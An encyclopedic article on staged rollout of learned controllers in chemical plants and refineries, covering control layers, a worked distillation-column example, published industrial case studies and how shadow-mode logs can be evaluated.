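# Staged rollout of learned controllers in process plants, from shadow mode to closed-loop control

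## How a plant is controlled and where a learned controller fits

Staged rollout introduces a new controller to a process plant by giving it authority in steps. At first the controller computes moves that nobody carries out. Later it advises the operators, then writes values that an operator approves one by one, and finally acts alone within limits. Chemical plants, refineries, gas plants and large cooling systems use staged rollout for learned controllers, whose decisions come from a model or policy fitted to plant data or trained in a simulator. One such controller runs a distillation column at ENEOS Materials, a Japanese chemical company. A bad move can spoil product, shut down a unit or injure people, and its full effect may take an hour or more to appear.

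Engineers developed most of the staged rollout method before learned controllers existed, while putting model predictive control (MPC) into service. A learned controller usually takes the place MPC would otherwise have in the plant.

### The layers of control

Instruments and valves form the bottom layer of control, and faults in them keep the layers above from working properly. A sticking valve, for instance, does not move until its signal has changed by some minimum amount. Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou (2009), in *MPC*, a review of industrial practice, put the tolerable limit for sticking at roughly 2 percent. In McMillan and Weiner's *Model Predictive Control* (2013), a series of interviews with Darby, the control engineer Greg McMillan recalls plants where valves did not respond to steps smaller than 5 percent.

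The next layer, the base layer, runs in the distributed control system (DCS), the plant's main control computers. It consists of many small feedback loops that act every few seconds or faster. Each loop holds one flow, level, pressure or temperature at its setpoint, the target value. Most loops use PI or PID control. In a PI controller, the proportional part (P) responds to the present error, and the integral part (I) keeps adding correction while any error remains. Engineers often stack two loops in a cascade. For example, a temperature controller adjusts the setpoint of a steam-flow controller, which moves the valve. If the steam pressure drops, the flow loop corrects for it before the temperature has changed much.

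Supervisory control sits above the base layer, and MPC is its standard form in refineries and petrochemical plants. An MPC controller uses a model of the process to predict future values of the controlled variables (temperatures, compositions, pressures). It computes a sequence of moves that brings the predictions to their targets without breaking any limits. It then makes only the first move, takes new measurements and plans again. According to Darby and colleagues, it typically does this every 30 seconds to 2 minutes, and its moves are usually new setpoints for base-layer loops. For a large application, Seborg and colleagues (2011), in the textbook *Process Dynamics and Control*, give typical upper figures of 40 controlled and 20 manipulated variables. Qin and Badgwell (2003) surveyed MPC vendors and counted about 4,500 applications in mid-1999, more than half of them in refining and petrochemicals.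 Planning and scheduling set the targets for the supervisory layer over hours or days.

Operators work across all of these layers. They can put a single loop in manual and set the valve themselves, change the limits that MPC must respect, or switch MPC off. They do this when they distrust a controller. Darby and colleagues describe operators who "pinch" a manipulated variable, setting its upper and lower limits so close together that the controller can hardly move it. McMillan believes operators will take a controller off-line if they do not understand it, even if its models are perfect.

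An interlock closes a fuel valve or stops a compressor when a measurement crosses a hard limit, regardless of what any controller commands, and it usually has its own sensors and logic. Adding a learned controller does not change the interlocks. They are still a poor substitute for good control, because each trip reduces production and restarting a unit is hazardous.

### A worked example

Take a distillation column, invented for illustration, that steam heats from below. The steam-flow setpoint is normally 20 tonnes per hour (t/h), and more steam makes the column hotter. Three numbers describe the response of the column temperature:

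- The gain K is 2 °C per t/h: one extra tonne per hour, held for good, ends in a rise of 2 °C.
- The dead time θ is 5 minutes, during which nothing happens.
- The time constant τ is 20 minutes, the time the temperature needs, once it starts to move, to cover about 63 percent of the change.

If the steam setpoint steps by Δu at time zero, the temperature changes after the dead time by

ΔT(t) = K Δu (1 − e^(−(t − θ)/τ))

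This is the first-order-plus-time-delay model that Seborg and colleagues use to introduce MPC. For a step from 20 to 21 t/h, it gives a temperature rise of 0.44 °C after 10 minutes, 1.26 °C after 25 minutes and 1.73 °C after 45 minutes. The temperature has practically settled after 105 minutes, which is the dead time plus five time constants. The controller in this example acts every 5 minutes, so it makes about twenty more decisions before the full effect of the first is visible.

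The same process can be written in steps of 5 minutes. Let x be the deviation of the temperature from its normal value and u the deviation of the steam setpoint from 20 t/h. Then

x[k+1] = 0.779 x[k] + 0.442 u[k−1]

where 0.779 is e^(−5/20) and 0.442 is 2 × (1 − 0.779), both rounded. The steam term carries the index k−1 because the dead time lasts exactly one step.

The prior control (whatever ran the process before the learned controller) is a PI temperature controller that writes the steam-flow setpoint every 5 minutes. The inner steam-flow loop moves the valve and stays in service whether an operator or a controller chooses its setpoint. A learned controller on this column would only take over choosing the steam-flow setpoint.

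### Open loop and closed loop

The step from 20 to 21 t/h was an open-loop test, in which somebody changed the steam flow, held it there and watched the temperature. In closed loop, the controller uses the temperature measurement to adjust the steam flow, which changes the next measurement.

The difference matters to anyone learning from plant records. Suppose colder feed arrives that would lower the column temperature by 1 °C if nobody touched the steam. The PI controller adds steam until the error is gone, which takes 0.5 t/h at a gain of 2 °C per t/h. The records show more steam and an unchanged temperature. An analyst who does not know about the feed could conclude that steam has no effect. From the transition alone, when the temperature was low and the steam was rising, the analyst might even conclude that steam cools the column. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022), a guide to the analysis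 of process data, warns of this change of sign in models fitted to closed-loop records. Its remedy for a single loop starts with the plant's data archive, which normally stores whether the loop was in automatic or manual at the time.

MPC engineers traditionally avoid this problem by running experiments. They step each manipulated variable 8 to 15 times in a plant test that runs around the clock and, according to Qin and Badgwell, can last 5 to 15 days. Darby and colleagues report that testing and model fitting often take more than half of the project. A team that trains a controller on archived data avoids that effort, but most of the data was recorded while some other controller was running.

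### Three kinds of learned controller

Reinforcement learning produces a policy, a function (usually a neural network) that turns recent measurements directly into a move. The training algorithm tries moves, scores the results with a reward, and adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. For the example column, the reward might penalize temperature error and steam use. Training normally takes place in a simulator because the early moves are bad. Once trained, the policy needs very little computation to turn temperatures and past steam setpoints into the next setpoint.

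A second design keeps the structure of MPC but replaces the model with a neural network fitted to plant data. The network predicts the temperature, and an optimizer searches for the moves with the best predicted result. Products of this kind have been on the market for decades. Qin and Badgwell found neural networks in two commercial MPC products, and the main weakness they described is that the slope of a common sigmoidal network falls towards zero outside the range of its training data. For the column, the model would then predict that steam has almost no effect, and the optimizer could set the steam flow very high. One of the products, Aspen Target, computed a confidence index as it ran and gradually switched from the network to a linear model when the index was low.

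The third kind, a surrogate, is a fast approximation of a physics simulation. Engineers often have a detailed simulation built on mass and energy balances that is too slow for an optimizer to run thousands of times between two control moves. They run it in advance over many conditions and fit the surrogate to the results, and the optimizer then searches the surrogate instead. Unlike archived data, the surrogate's training data can include conditions the plant has never operated under. However, any error in the simulation carries over to the surrogate, and the fitting adds some more.

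In practice the kinds overlap. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) surveys many hybrid models in which a data-driven part corrects a physical one. According to the survey, physical models are more likely to hold outside the conditions used to fit them, but a hybrid may do no better than its physical part alone when conditions differ drastically from the training set. Any of these designs can be wrong under conditions its developers did not cover, and the plant will eventually encounter such conditions.

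### The ladder of stages

The table sets out the usual order. Plants skip or merge stages, and the names vary.

| Stage | Who or what moves the process | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Prior control runs the plant; the learned controller moves only a simulated process | The controller exploits errors in the simulator, and its good results mislead the team |
| Shadow mode | Prior control; the learned controller reads live data and logs its moves | People take sensible-looking logs as proof that the controller would run the plant well |
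| Advisory mode | The operator, who enters a recommendation by hand or ignores it | An operator follows bad advice, or the extra display distracts from the process |
| Operator-approved mode | The system writes the setpoint after an operator approves that move | A software fault writes a wrong value; approval turns into habit |
| Closed loop within tight limits | The learned controller, inside a narrow range | The controller reacts to the results of its own moves and may oscillate; nobody checks each move |
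| Closed loop within wider limits | The learned controller, over more of the plant's range | Larger errors reach the process, in conditions with less data behind them; operators get less practice |

This order comes from MPC commissioning. In Seborg and colleagues' procedure, a newly installed controller first runs in a "prediction mode", in which the existing control system keeps running the process while engineers compare the model's predictions with the measurements. When the predictions are good enough, the engineers check whether the calculated moves are reasonable. The moves go to the DCS as setpoints only after that check. Qin and Badgwell found the same order in the vendors' own procedures, which start with closed-loop simulation, then test the predictions in "open-loop mode" (the controller calculates moves, but they are not sent to the process), and then close the loop. They add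 that even very thorough simulation usually cannot cover every scenario, which is a good reason to have the later stages.

The narrow first limits come from the same practice. Siemens' *MPC10x10* (2014), an application note on commissioning an MPC controller on a simulated chemical plant, has the engineer check the predictions while the controller is still in manual. The predictions must start at the current measurements and, if nobody moves anything, end where the measurements end. The note suggests that very cautious engineers set narrow limits around the present value of each manipulated variable before the first switch to automatic. Some MPC software has a shadow-mode setting. GE Vernova's *General Parameters*, a product reference page, lists a "warm" state in which the controller runs but only repeats the current values of the manipulated variables.

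MPC commissioning procedures do not fit learned controllers perfectly. Their first check compares a prediction with a measurement, which engineers can also do for a neural process model or a surrogate. A reinforcement learning policy usually outputs a move without a forecast, so engineers can judge only its moves. All three MPC procedures also lack the advisory and operator-approved stages, going straight from checked calculations to closed loop.

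The terms also vary in meaning between sources. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) reports "advisor mode" results for an MPC controller that keeps learning, but the controller computed moves for 16 past production batches and no operator acted on them, which is closer to shadow mode in the table's terms. *BALLAST* (2026) proposes a security system that keeps changing a control system's configuration to hinder attackers. Its move to a new plant has only three phases: 14 days of shadow mode, 14 days with doubled safety margins, and full operation.

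MPC commissioning typically takes two to three weeks, according to Darby and colleagues, and some operating conditions occur only at certain times of the year. A controller can therefore reach closed loop well before anyone has seen it run in summer heat or with an unusual feed, which is a reason to widen its limits slowly. But in a later interview with McMillan and Weiner, Darby says that limits set too tightly reduce the benefit of a controller or hide its problems. On the example column, a band of 0.5 t/h either side of 20 lets the controller shift the settled temperature by 1 °C at most. If a feed change lowers the temperature by 3 °C, a good controller and a mediocre one will both sit at the upper limit with 2 °C of error left, and engineers will not be able to tell from the records which is better.

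## Chemical plants and refineries that have given learned controllers authority

One of the most detailed public accounts of a staged rollout concerns a distillation column that ENEOS Materials runs in Yokkaichi, Japan. A learned controller supplied by the automation company Yokogawa has moved two of the column's valves since 2022, after six months in advisory mode. It replaced manual control by operators, not MPC. Gas plants and refineries have also reported using learned controllers, mostly with less detail about how the controllers were given authority.

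### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. Swings in the liquid level affect product quality, so operators had to hold the level steady. They also wanted to heat the column with as much waste heat as possible, because steam has to make up any shortfall. Rain or snow could quickly upset the balance by changing the air temperature. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article that Yokogawa sponsored, operators adjusted the two valves about every 15 minutes. The plant's staff recall in a Yokogawa interview, *"A world's first" is now routine*, that they tried to automate the valves with the DCS and with advanced process control (APC), the industry's name for MPC and related supervisory methods, but neither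 worked.

Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, told Yokogawa's 2026 user conference that the company chose the column because it wanted a process that still needed frequent operator actions, had useful data and offered a real gain in stability, quality or energy use. It did not want to replace PID or APC where they already worked well. The column also suited a first trial because a crew had run it by hand every day and could do so again at short notice.

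The project began in August 2020 with a subsidy from Japan's industry ministry, when the chemical company JSR still owned the plant. Yokogawa trained the controller with Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), a reinforcement learning algorithm it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the institute, says the algorithm's main strength is that it finds a robust policy in a limited number of learning trials, even with many sensors and valves. Yokogawa had already tried FKDPP on a three-tank water rig for training operators and on a simulated vinyl acetate plant.

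The team first built a dynamic simulator of the column and trained FKDPP on it. Control Global reports that the team used actual plant data to build it, while Yokogawa (2022), the announcement of the field test, lists design information for the plant. Both may be true, since engineers often build a simulator from design documents and then tune it to plant records. A simulator made from design documents alone would not reflect changes since construction, such as fouled heat exchangers or worn valves.

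Engineers then reviewed the policy by running it on past operating data to see whether it was stable and what it did when the plant had been in trouble. If they could not explain its behavior, or the energy benefit was unclear, they retrained it. Next they ran it on live data, where they also checked product quality and asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with the controller's instructions.

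For six months the operators reviewed the controller's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. Sakura said this "reduced the risk and helped operators understand and trust the model". If the operators kept making one adjustment every 15 minutes, as they had before, they reviewed roughly 17,000 recommendations. Neither company has reported how many the operators rejected or whether the rejection rate fell over time. Those figures would be better evidence of the controller's readiness than the length of the review period.

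The accounts mention no operator-approved mode between the typing and closed-loop control. In closed loop, the controller changed the valves directly. Rule-based limits restricted its moves, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could stop it and return to conventional DCS operation. JSR and Yokogawa had also planned what to do if the AI system malfunctioned. Sakura said the key principle was that the AI model "was never the only safety barrier". The companies have not published the rule-based limits, so outsiders cannot tell how tightly the controller was restricted.

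The first closed-loop run lasted 35 days (840 hours), from January 17 to February 21, 2022, with no manual takeover and no off-spec product. At their previous rate, operators would have adjusted the valves more than 3,300 times in that period. One member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls during the run from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was adjusting the valves in ways they had not thought of. They had already been reading its advice for six months. The operators could have stopped the controller themselves but asked first, and presumably somebody told them to leave it running, so the lack of manual takeovers does not mean they never wanted to intervene.

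After a scheduled maintenance shutdown, the test resumed and ran for about a year. Outside temperatures varied by about 40 °C over the seasons, and the composition of the feed changed daily. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023, and by the 2026 conference it had been in routine production for more than four years, including regular shutdowns, without model-related problems. In the interview, the staff say the controller works within 5 percent either side of the target level, and that they would like to narrow this to about 2 percent.

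The same controller may not have done all of this. Yokogawa (2023), the announcement of the formal adoption, lists as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during the shutdown. According to the interview, however, a new version "with even higher stability" began operation in April 2022, after the shutdown. If the interview is right, the 35-day run and the following year tested two different policies, and the four years are the service life of an application that its owners have revised at least once.

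The best-known result is a 40 percent cut in steam use and the related CO₂ emissions. Yokogawa specified in a footnote to its 2023 announcement that the baseline is the steam the plant had previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the saving may be smaller as a share of all the steam the column uses.

More importantly, the 40 percent steam saving is relative to manual operation. An operator made a change every 15 minutes and, according to the staff, could not work both valves at once. Any automatic controller that moved the two valves together every minute or so might have saved some of the same steam, but nobody can say how much because the plant had tried to build a conventional one and failed. The figure therefore shows the effect of automating the valves, not how much better a learned controller is than a good conventional one. It also comes only from the user and the vendor, and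 neither explains how it allowed for differences in feed, production rate or weather between the two periods.

In 2022 the companies based their claim to a world first on Yokogawa's own survey of AI that directly changes manipulated variables in chemical plants. Qin and Badgwell had found neural networks in commercial MPC products two decades earlier, so the claim holds only if such products do not count as AI. In 2023 the companies claimed only the first formal adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant, which is easier to defend.

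### Several agents at the Fadhili gas plant

On October 29, Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger application of FKDPP, at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several coordinated learned controllers, called agents, run the acid gas removal unit. The unit washes hydrogen sulfide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas with an amine solution, then heats the solution with steam to drive off those gases so it can be reused. Using too little amine or steam leaves the natural gas off specification, while using too much wastes energy.

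Yokogawa describes these agents' control of the process as direct and autonomous, and nothing in the announcement suggests that an operator approves their moves. According to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents*, Yokogawa trained the agents in a simulator, evaluated their reliability and validity, and then connected them to the plant's DCS so that the existing safety functions still applied. The rollout optimized one part of the unit after another, in three phases, until the agents controlled the core process. It is unknown whether the agents ever ran in shadow or advisory mode.

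The agents' authority at Fadhili thus expanded area by area. This makes sense for a unit with several agents, because the amine circulates through all the sections and one agent's moves disturb the next section. Engineers who start with a single section can see what one agent does before they add another. But each new agent also changes the process that the earlier ones control, so success in the first phase is weaker evidence that the third will succeed than it may seem.

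The reported gains are 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam, about 5 percent less power, steadier operation and far fewer manual interventions. These were initial results, and a detailed evaluation was still under way when they were announced. The announcement included neither the measurement period nor the baseline, which could be operators, PID loops or an MPC controller. Aramco and Yokogawa do not appear to have published the outcome of the evaluation since.

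Trade press coverage has not filled the gap. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* repeats the same figures and claims that the agents can adapt to scenarios outside their training. That goes further than the vendor, Yokogawa, which defines autonomous control AI as able to handle unfamiliar situations only "to a certain extent".

### Neural optimizers in refineries

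Much of the published material on learned controllers in refineries concerns Imubit, a company that sells closed-loop optimizers based on neural networks. *AI optimisation in closed-loop control* (Tan, 2026), written by an Imubit consultant for the trade magazine *Petroleum Technology Quarterly*, describes the design. Imubit first fits a neural network to years of plant data. The network takes in the last one to two hours of measurements and predicts how the unit will respond. A reinforcement learning agent then trains on this network until it has learned to maximize an economic objective, such as product margin, without breaking equipment limits. In the plant, the agent issues new setpoints every few minutes.

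Aspen Target and the other neural MPC products of the 1990s searched for the best moves while the plant was running, whereas Imubit's agent searches for them beforehand, during training. In both designs, the neural network can learn a response with the wrong sign from closed-loop records. An agent trained on such a network for hundreds of thousands of runs will learn to move the controls in the wrong direction.

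The clearest refinery case is Big West Oil, which operates a refinery of 36,000 barrels a day in North Salt Lake City, Utah. Travis Legrande of Big West and Mitchell McCloud of Imubit co-wrote the account in PTQ's *Q3 2025 Issue*. The first application was the debutanizer, a column that separates light olefins from the gasoline made in the refinery's catalytic cracker. The column was too small and ran close to flooding, the point at which rising vapor stops liquid from draining down it. Operators therefore ran it cautiously, and the results varied with whoever was on shift.

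The controller adjusted the heat supplied to the bottom of the column and the temperature of the liquid returned to the top. Senior operators checked the model's predictions during development and took part in training sessions. Big West began with this column because the model was fairly simple and its staff, who were new to the technology, could follow the controller's moves. Operation improved within a day or two, and throughput eventually rose by 2 percent. According to PTQ, the controller runs on an on-site computer connected to the APC or DCS and isolated from the cloud system where Imubit trains it.

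Legrande and McCloud do not give dates or durations for the stages at Big West. In PTQ's *Catalysis 2026 Issue*, Tan writes that the vendor's controllers generally start in advisory mode so that operators can compare the recommendations with their own judgment before the loop is closed. Tan does not name a site that did this or give the evidence that ended the advisory period. Tan also reports a gain of about 1.9 percent in total yield over the life of a catalyst at an unnamed "reference site".

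A vendor's case study by Buenemann, in *Closed-loop control on a refinery debutanizer, FCC riser and diesel stripper*, covers three applications at an unnamed U.S. refinery and is more specific about what came before:

- On the debutanizer, operators changed one variable, waited a few hours for the result and then made the next change. The controller moves both variables continuously.
- On the catalytic cracker's riser, the pipe where the cracking reaction takes place, operators changed the temperature about once a week. The controller changes it continuously in small moves.
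- On the diesel stripper, the laboratory measured the flash point three or four times a day, and operators kept several degrees above the legal minimum to be safe. The controller works from a continuous prediction of the flash point, and the refinery has narrowed the margin.

All three baselines are manual, as at Yokkaichi, and a riser temperature that changes once a week is an easy baseline to beat. The case study is unusual in reporting a setback. The gain on the cracker slowed after upstream changes altered the feed quality, and the refinery and Imubit had to retrain the model on new data.

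The refinery in Buenemann's case study may well be Big West's. Both have an undersized debutanizer that limits the cracker, and both controllers work with the heat at the bottom of the column and the temperature at the top. When case studies are anonymous, it is hard to rule out counting the same column twice in a total of published successes.

Imubit's controllers run in closed loop, but operators keep a good deal of control over them. According to Buenemann, the controllers write targets to the existing APC or DCS within limits that plant engineers set, and an operator who distrusts a controller's moves can switch it off. Operators can also change the controller's constraints and move limits from the control room, according to Imubit's product page *Operations Center*. They can therefore tighten the limits until the controller does almost nothing, as they do with MPC, and the site could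 still truthfully report that it is in service.

Other refiners that Imubit lists as customers include the Swedish fuel company Preem, which began work in 2025 on the catalytic cracker at its Lysekil refinery, and the Central European company MOL Group, which runs the software in closed loop on the same type of unit. ENEOS, the parent of ENEOS Materials, has also worked with the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks on a learned control system at Kawasaki.

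### Systems for the whole control room

Two recent projects, in Abu Dhabi and China's Shandong province, aim to do the work of an entire control room, but their announcements are much vaguer about how much authority the controllers have.

In June 2025, the petrochemical company Borouge and the control-system maker Honeywell set out to test AI-powered operation at Borouge's complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. *Honeywell and Borouge Launch AI-Powered Autonomous Petrochemical Operations in UAE* (2025) describes a plan for the industry's first AI-driven control room for full-scale, real-time operation. By January 2026, the companies had completed a proof of concept in a live production environment. *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026) reports that the results "indicate the potential" for up to 20 percent more efficiency, 20 percent less downtime and operating costs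 up to 15 percent lower. These are projections, and the announcement includes no measured change at the plant.

In June 2026, Honeywell (2026) presented Experion Cognition, the product that came out of this work. It watches for abnormal situations and, in several pilots, predicted them on average 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm. It is unclear whether the product only advises operators at Ruwais or also acts. Honeywell describes a platform that makes "recommendations and automated decisions" and agents that act on behalf of the operator, which could mean anything from on-screen messages to closed-loop control. It does not say which variables the agents could change or whether an operator had to approve a change. The company's head of process automation spoke of bringing autonomous control rooms "into production", but according to the same announcement, Borouge is still working to demonstrate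 the technology's potential.

An agent that steps in when something goes wrong works in the conditions for which plant records contain the fewest examples, whereas the Yokkaichi controller mostly handles ordinary operation. A warning 5 minutes ahead is useful even if it is sometimes false, but an automatic response to a false warning would disturb a process that was running normally.

The Shandong project is at Jingbo Petrochemical, a refiner whose products include asphalt. The Chinese automation company Supcon installed its Time-series Pre-trained Transformer (TPT) there, a large model trained on sequences of measurements, along with agents for separate tasks. According to Sina Finance's *人民日报报道* (2026), switching crude oils used to take 8 hours and more than 100 manual operations. The system has automated these switches and those between asphalt grades. It also keeps the outlet temperatures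 of two furnaces within 1 °C, where they used to vary by 2 °C. Manual actions in the control room have fallen by about 80 percent.

The Jingbo system therefore acts on crude and grade changes. Zhao Peihui, a control engineer at the plant, says operators now supervise and check, whereas they used to operate the unit themselves. That description doesn't rule out operators approving certain steps, and the article doesn't give an order of stages, any limits or any trial periods. Other parts of the system only inform people, by predicting product quality, assessing the condition of 31 pumps, answering questions and writing reports.

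Two of the article's figures are less firm than they first appear. The article first presents a 90 percent fall in alarms and an annual benefit of more than 5 million yuan as verifiable results, but later describes the fall in alarms as an estimate and the benefit as a projection of about 5 million yuan. The article is also promotional. PR Newswire carried the same story as a press release, *中控技术TPT获人民日报报道 赋能京博石化迈向AI驱动自主运行* (2026), on the same day, November 3, 2026.

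### Gaps in the published record

Every performance figure above comes from the controller's seller, its buyer, or both. Additional articles about a site add little evidence, because trade magazines mostly repeat the companies' announcements. None of the accounts includes an independent measurement, or a trial that alternated between the learned controller and the previous control method on the same unit under similar conditions.

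Selection bias makes this worse, because a vendor needs the customer's consent to publish a named case, and neither has much reason to publicize a controller that operators switched off after a month. PTQ reports that Imubit has more than 90 refining applications, but not how many still run, how many hours a year they are in service, or how many projects ended in advisory mode because the recommendations were not good enough. The few sites with published results could be typical of the 90 or the best of them.

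Some projects appear to have disappointed. The Big West article in PTQ says that many early adopters struggled to get from a pilot to a whole plant. Hydrocarbon Processing's *ChemE Day 1* (2026) reports that speakers from technology suppliers at a June 2026 industry panel described North American companies as more cautious than those in the Middle East, partly because earlier digital experiments had not delivered what they expected. Neither article names a project or explains what went wrong. The only specific failures in the Yokkaichi account are the earlier attempts with DCS and APC, which make the learned controller look better.

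Reports of failures would be especially useful to anyone planning a rollout, but these accounts leave them out. The successes show that some plants have gone from simulator to closed loop without a reported accident, but not how often the early stages caught a bad controller, because a controller that failed its advisory period would not appear in a story about closed-loop control. The table lists what each account contains.

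| Site and process | Stages reported | Authority held | Baseline | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS Materials, Yokkaichi: butadiene column | Simulator; engineering review; six months of advice; closed loop | Acts: moves two valves within rule-based limits | Manual control | User and vendor (Yokogawa, Control Global) |
| Aramco, Fadhili: acid gas removal | Simulator; evaluation; three phases, section by section | Acts: several agents control the unit directly | Unknown | Vendor and user, initial results only (Gas Processing News) |
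| Big West Oil, Utah: debutanizer | Simulator; operators' check of predictions; closed loop | Acts: adjusts bottom heat and top temperature; operators can switch it off | Operators' earlier practice | User and vendor together (PTQ) |
| Unnamed U.S. refinery: debutanizer, cracker riser, diesel stripper | Operator training; closed loop | Acts: writes targets to APC or DCS within engineers' limits | Manual adjustment; no percentages for the gains | Vendor (Buenemann) |
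| Borouge, Ruwais: abnormal situations in the control room | Trials in 2025; live proof of concept | Unclear: "recommendations and automated decisions" | None; potential gains only | Vendor and user (Honeywell) |
| Jingbo Petrochemical, Shandong: crude distillation and asphalt | None | Acts on crude and grade changes; informs operators elsewhere | Earlier, largely manual operation; some figures are estimates | Promotional article (Sina Finance) |

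## What a shadow-mode comparison can show

In shadow mode, the learned controller only logs its moves. The log is good for finding faults in the data, the software and the limits, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the learned controller would run the plant better. *LC-Opt* (2025), a proposal for controlling liquid cooling in data centers, plans a shadow phase in which operators can "verify performance on real-world data without any risk". The risk to the process is close to zero because the logged moves have almost no effect on it, but for the same reason operators cannot measure the controller's performance.

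### The shadow log

Suppose a learned controller runs in shadow mode on the example column. Every 5 minutes, the software reads the temperature and the past steam setpoints, and the learned controller computes its own steam setpoint. The PI controller then writes the setpoint that the column uses. At the next cycle, the software records the new temperature. The table shows four cycles from an invented log, shortly after colder feed reached the column. Temperatures are deviations from normal in °C, and steam is in t/h.

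| Time | Temperature | Recommended steam | Steam the PI controller wrote | Predicted next temperature | Measured next temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 | −0.22 | 20.4 | 20.2 | −0.17 | −0.39 |
| 10:10 | −0.39 | 20.8 | 20.4 | −0.21 | −0.43 |
| 10:15 | −0.43 | none | 20.6 | none | −0.36 |
| 10:20 | −0.36 | 20.6 | 20.6 | −0.04 | −0.26 |

The predictions use the steam flow set by the PI controller. Nobody could check a prediction based on the recommended flow, because the column never received that flow.

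Time stamps matter because they show whether the software read a value before or after the PI controller acted. If it reads the steam setpoint just after the PI controller has changed it, the learned controller can more or less copy the new setpoint, and the two will appear to agree very well. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and international partners, recommends logging inputs, outputs and time stamps. It also favors designs that push data out of the control network without giving the AI system lasting access to that network. Shadow mode suits such a design because the learned controller doesn't need to send commands back.

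Some policies occasionally choose a random move to learn from it, which would show up in the log as disagreement. The sample code for a shadow comparison in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore switches this randomness off.

### What engineers can compute from the log

The simplest measure is the gap between the recommended and the actual move. In the three cycles with an answer, it is 0.2, 0.4 and 0 t/h, a mean of 0.2. This mean should be compared with a baseline. If the steam setpoint was 20.0 before 10:05, a program that repeated the previous setpoint would have matched the PI controller's moves slightly more closely than the learned controller did.

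When there are several manipulated variables, engineers have to scale the difference between the controllers' values for each one by its usual range, and leave out variables that have no effect at the time. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a factory heating network in which each boiler or generator has an on/off command and a setpoint that matters only while the unit is on. Two controllers that both leave a boiler off agree completely on that boiler, whatever temperatures they would have set for it.

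For controllers that contain a process model, one-step prediction error is the measured next temperature minus the predicted one. In the table, it is −0.22 °C every time. Random noise would change sign, so a constant error suggests that the model is missing something, in this case the colder feed. A monthly average could hide this error if warmer feed arrived on other days.

One in four answers here is missing or late. An answer counts as late if it arrives after the controller would have had to write the setpoint.

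The last measure is the share of recommendations that a limit would have changed. Suppose the team plans to start closed-loop control with a clamp of 0.5 t/h either side of 20. The clamp would have reduced two of the three recommendations, 20.8 and 20.6. But the PI controller also wrote 20.6 twice, so the clamp would have ruled out moves that the PI controller makes during an ordinary feed change. To measure this, engineers need a log of each recommendation before any clamp is applied. If the controller discards forbidden moves before it chooses, the log should also record which limits removed them.

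### When a model predicts well but controls badly

A project by DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane found that a low prediction error is weaker evidence than it looks. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned controller for chiller plants, which cool the water that air-conditions a building, at a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. Every 5 minutes, the controller chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. It ran the plant on alternate days with the previous controller, which followed fixed rules. The experiments therefore involved live control throughout, and the team did not call its comparisons shadow mode, but many of its checks can be done with only a log.

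The team's early models predicted well, but their predictions hardly changed when the settings did, so they were useless for choosing settings. The rules had kept many settings constant, so a model could predict well from the other measurements alone.

The engineers caught the problem with sensitivity tests. They took a recorded state of the plant, changed one setting in the model's input and compared the change in the prediction with what they expected from data and experience. In one test they moved a chiller's temperature setpoint half a degree Fahrenheit up or down from 42°F. In another they switched from two chillers to one, which should save energy at low load and use more at high load. They collected a few dozen such relationships, and the average deviation from them became the main criterion for deploying a new model. Sometimes they accepted a larger prediction error to get a model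 that responded properly to its settings.

A team can run the same tests on a shadow log without intervening in the plant. The tests also catch moves in the wrong direction, including those caused by the sign error that a model can learn from closed-loop records. On the example column, the team checks whether the predicted temperature rises when the steam input rises.

Even a model that responds to its inputs can get worse at control as it gets better at prediction. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, named this problem and showed that one-step accuracy is not always correlated with control performance. Pagadala (2026), in *History, Adaptation, and Hidden Gain*, reports an example from a simulation in which a neural network controls the firing rate of 64 artificial nerve cells with light. Longer training cut the one-step prediction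 error from between 1.6 and 1.9 Hz to 1.4 Hz, but the closed-loop tracking error rose from 1.3 to 1.9 Hz with the cells at their standard sensitivity to light. Follow-up tests suggested that the network had not properly learned how the effect of light varies with the cells' sensitivity. A distillation column is a very different system, but its gain also changes, for example when a heat exchanger fouls.

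### Faults that show up in a log

Bad sensor data is probably the most common problem a shadow run will reveal. In the chiller project, Luo and colleagues found missing values, physically impossible readings, sudden jumps, stuck sensors, and sensors whose units differed from those of the constants in the constraints. A unit error tends to produce a large, steady gap between the proposed and actual actions, since the controller reacts to a condition that does not exist. A stuck sensor produces a flat line while related measurements change.

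Sensor drift is harder to see, but the team found a way to check for it. When only one chiller is running, the water leaving it should be the same temperature as the water in the common supply pipe. The team plotted the two sensors' readings against each other and found errors that grew over time, and a jump when somebody recalibrated the chiller's sensors.

The team caught some data problems automatically, but others only by watching the controller closely or after it had lost control of the plant. In a shadow run, the same problems would have caused only delay. The list of faults from the first site also made the data review at the second much quicker.

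Slow computation is easy to detect in shadow mode if the controller runs on the hardware and data connections it will use later. The chiller controller had to answer within 1 minute of each 5-minute cycle. With only four values for each continuous setting, there were still about 10 million combinations, so the team had to cut them to about 100,000 for the model to score them in time.

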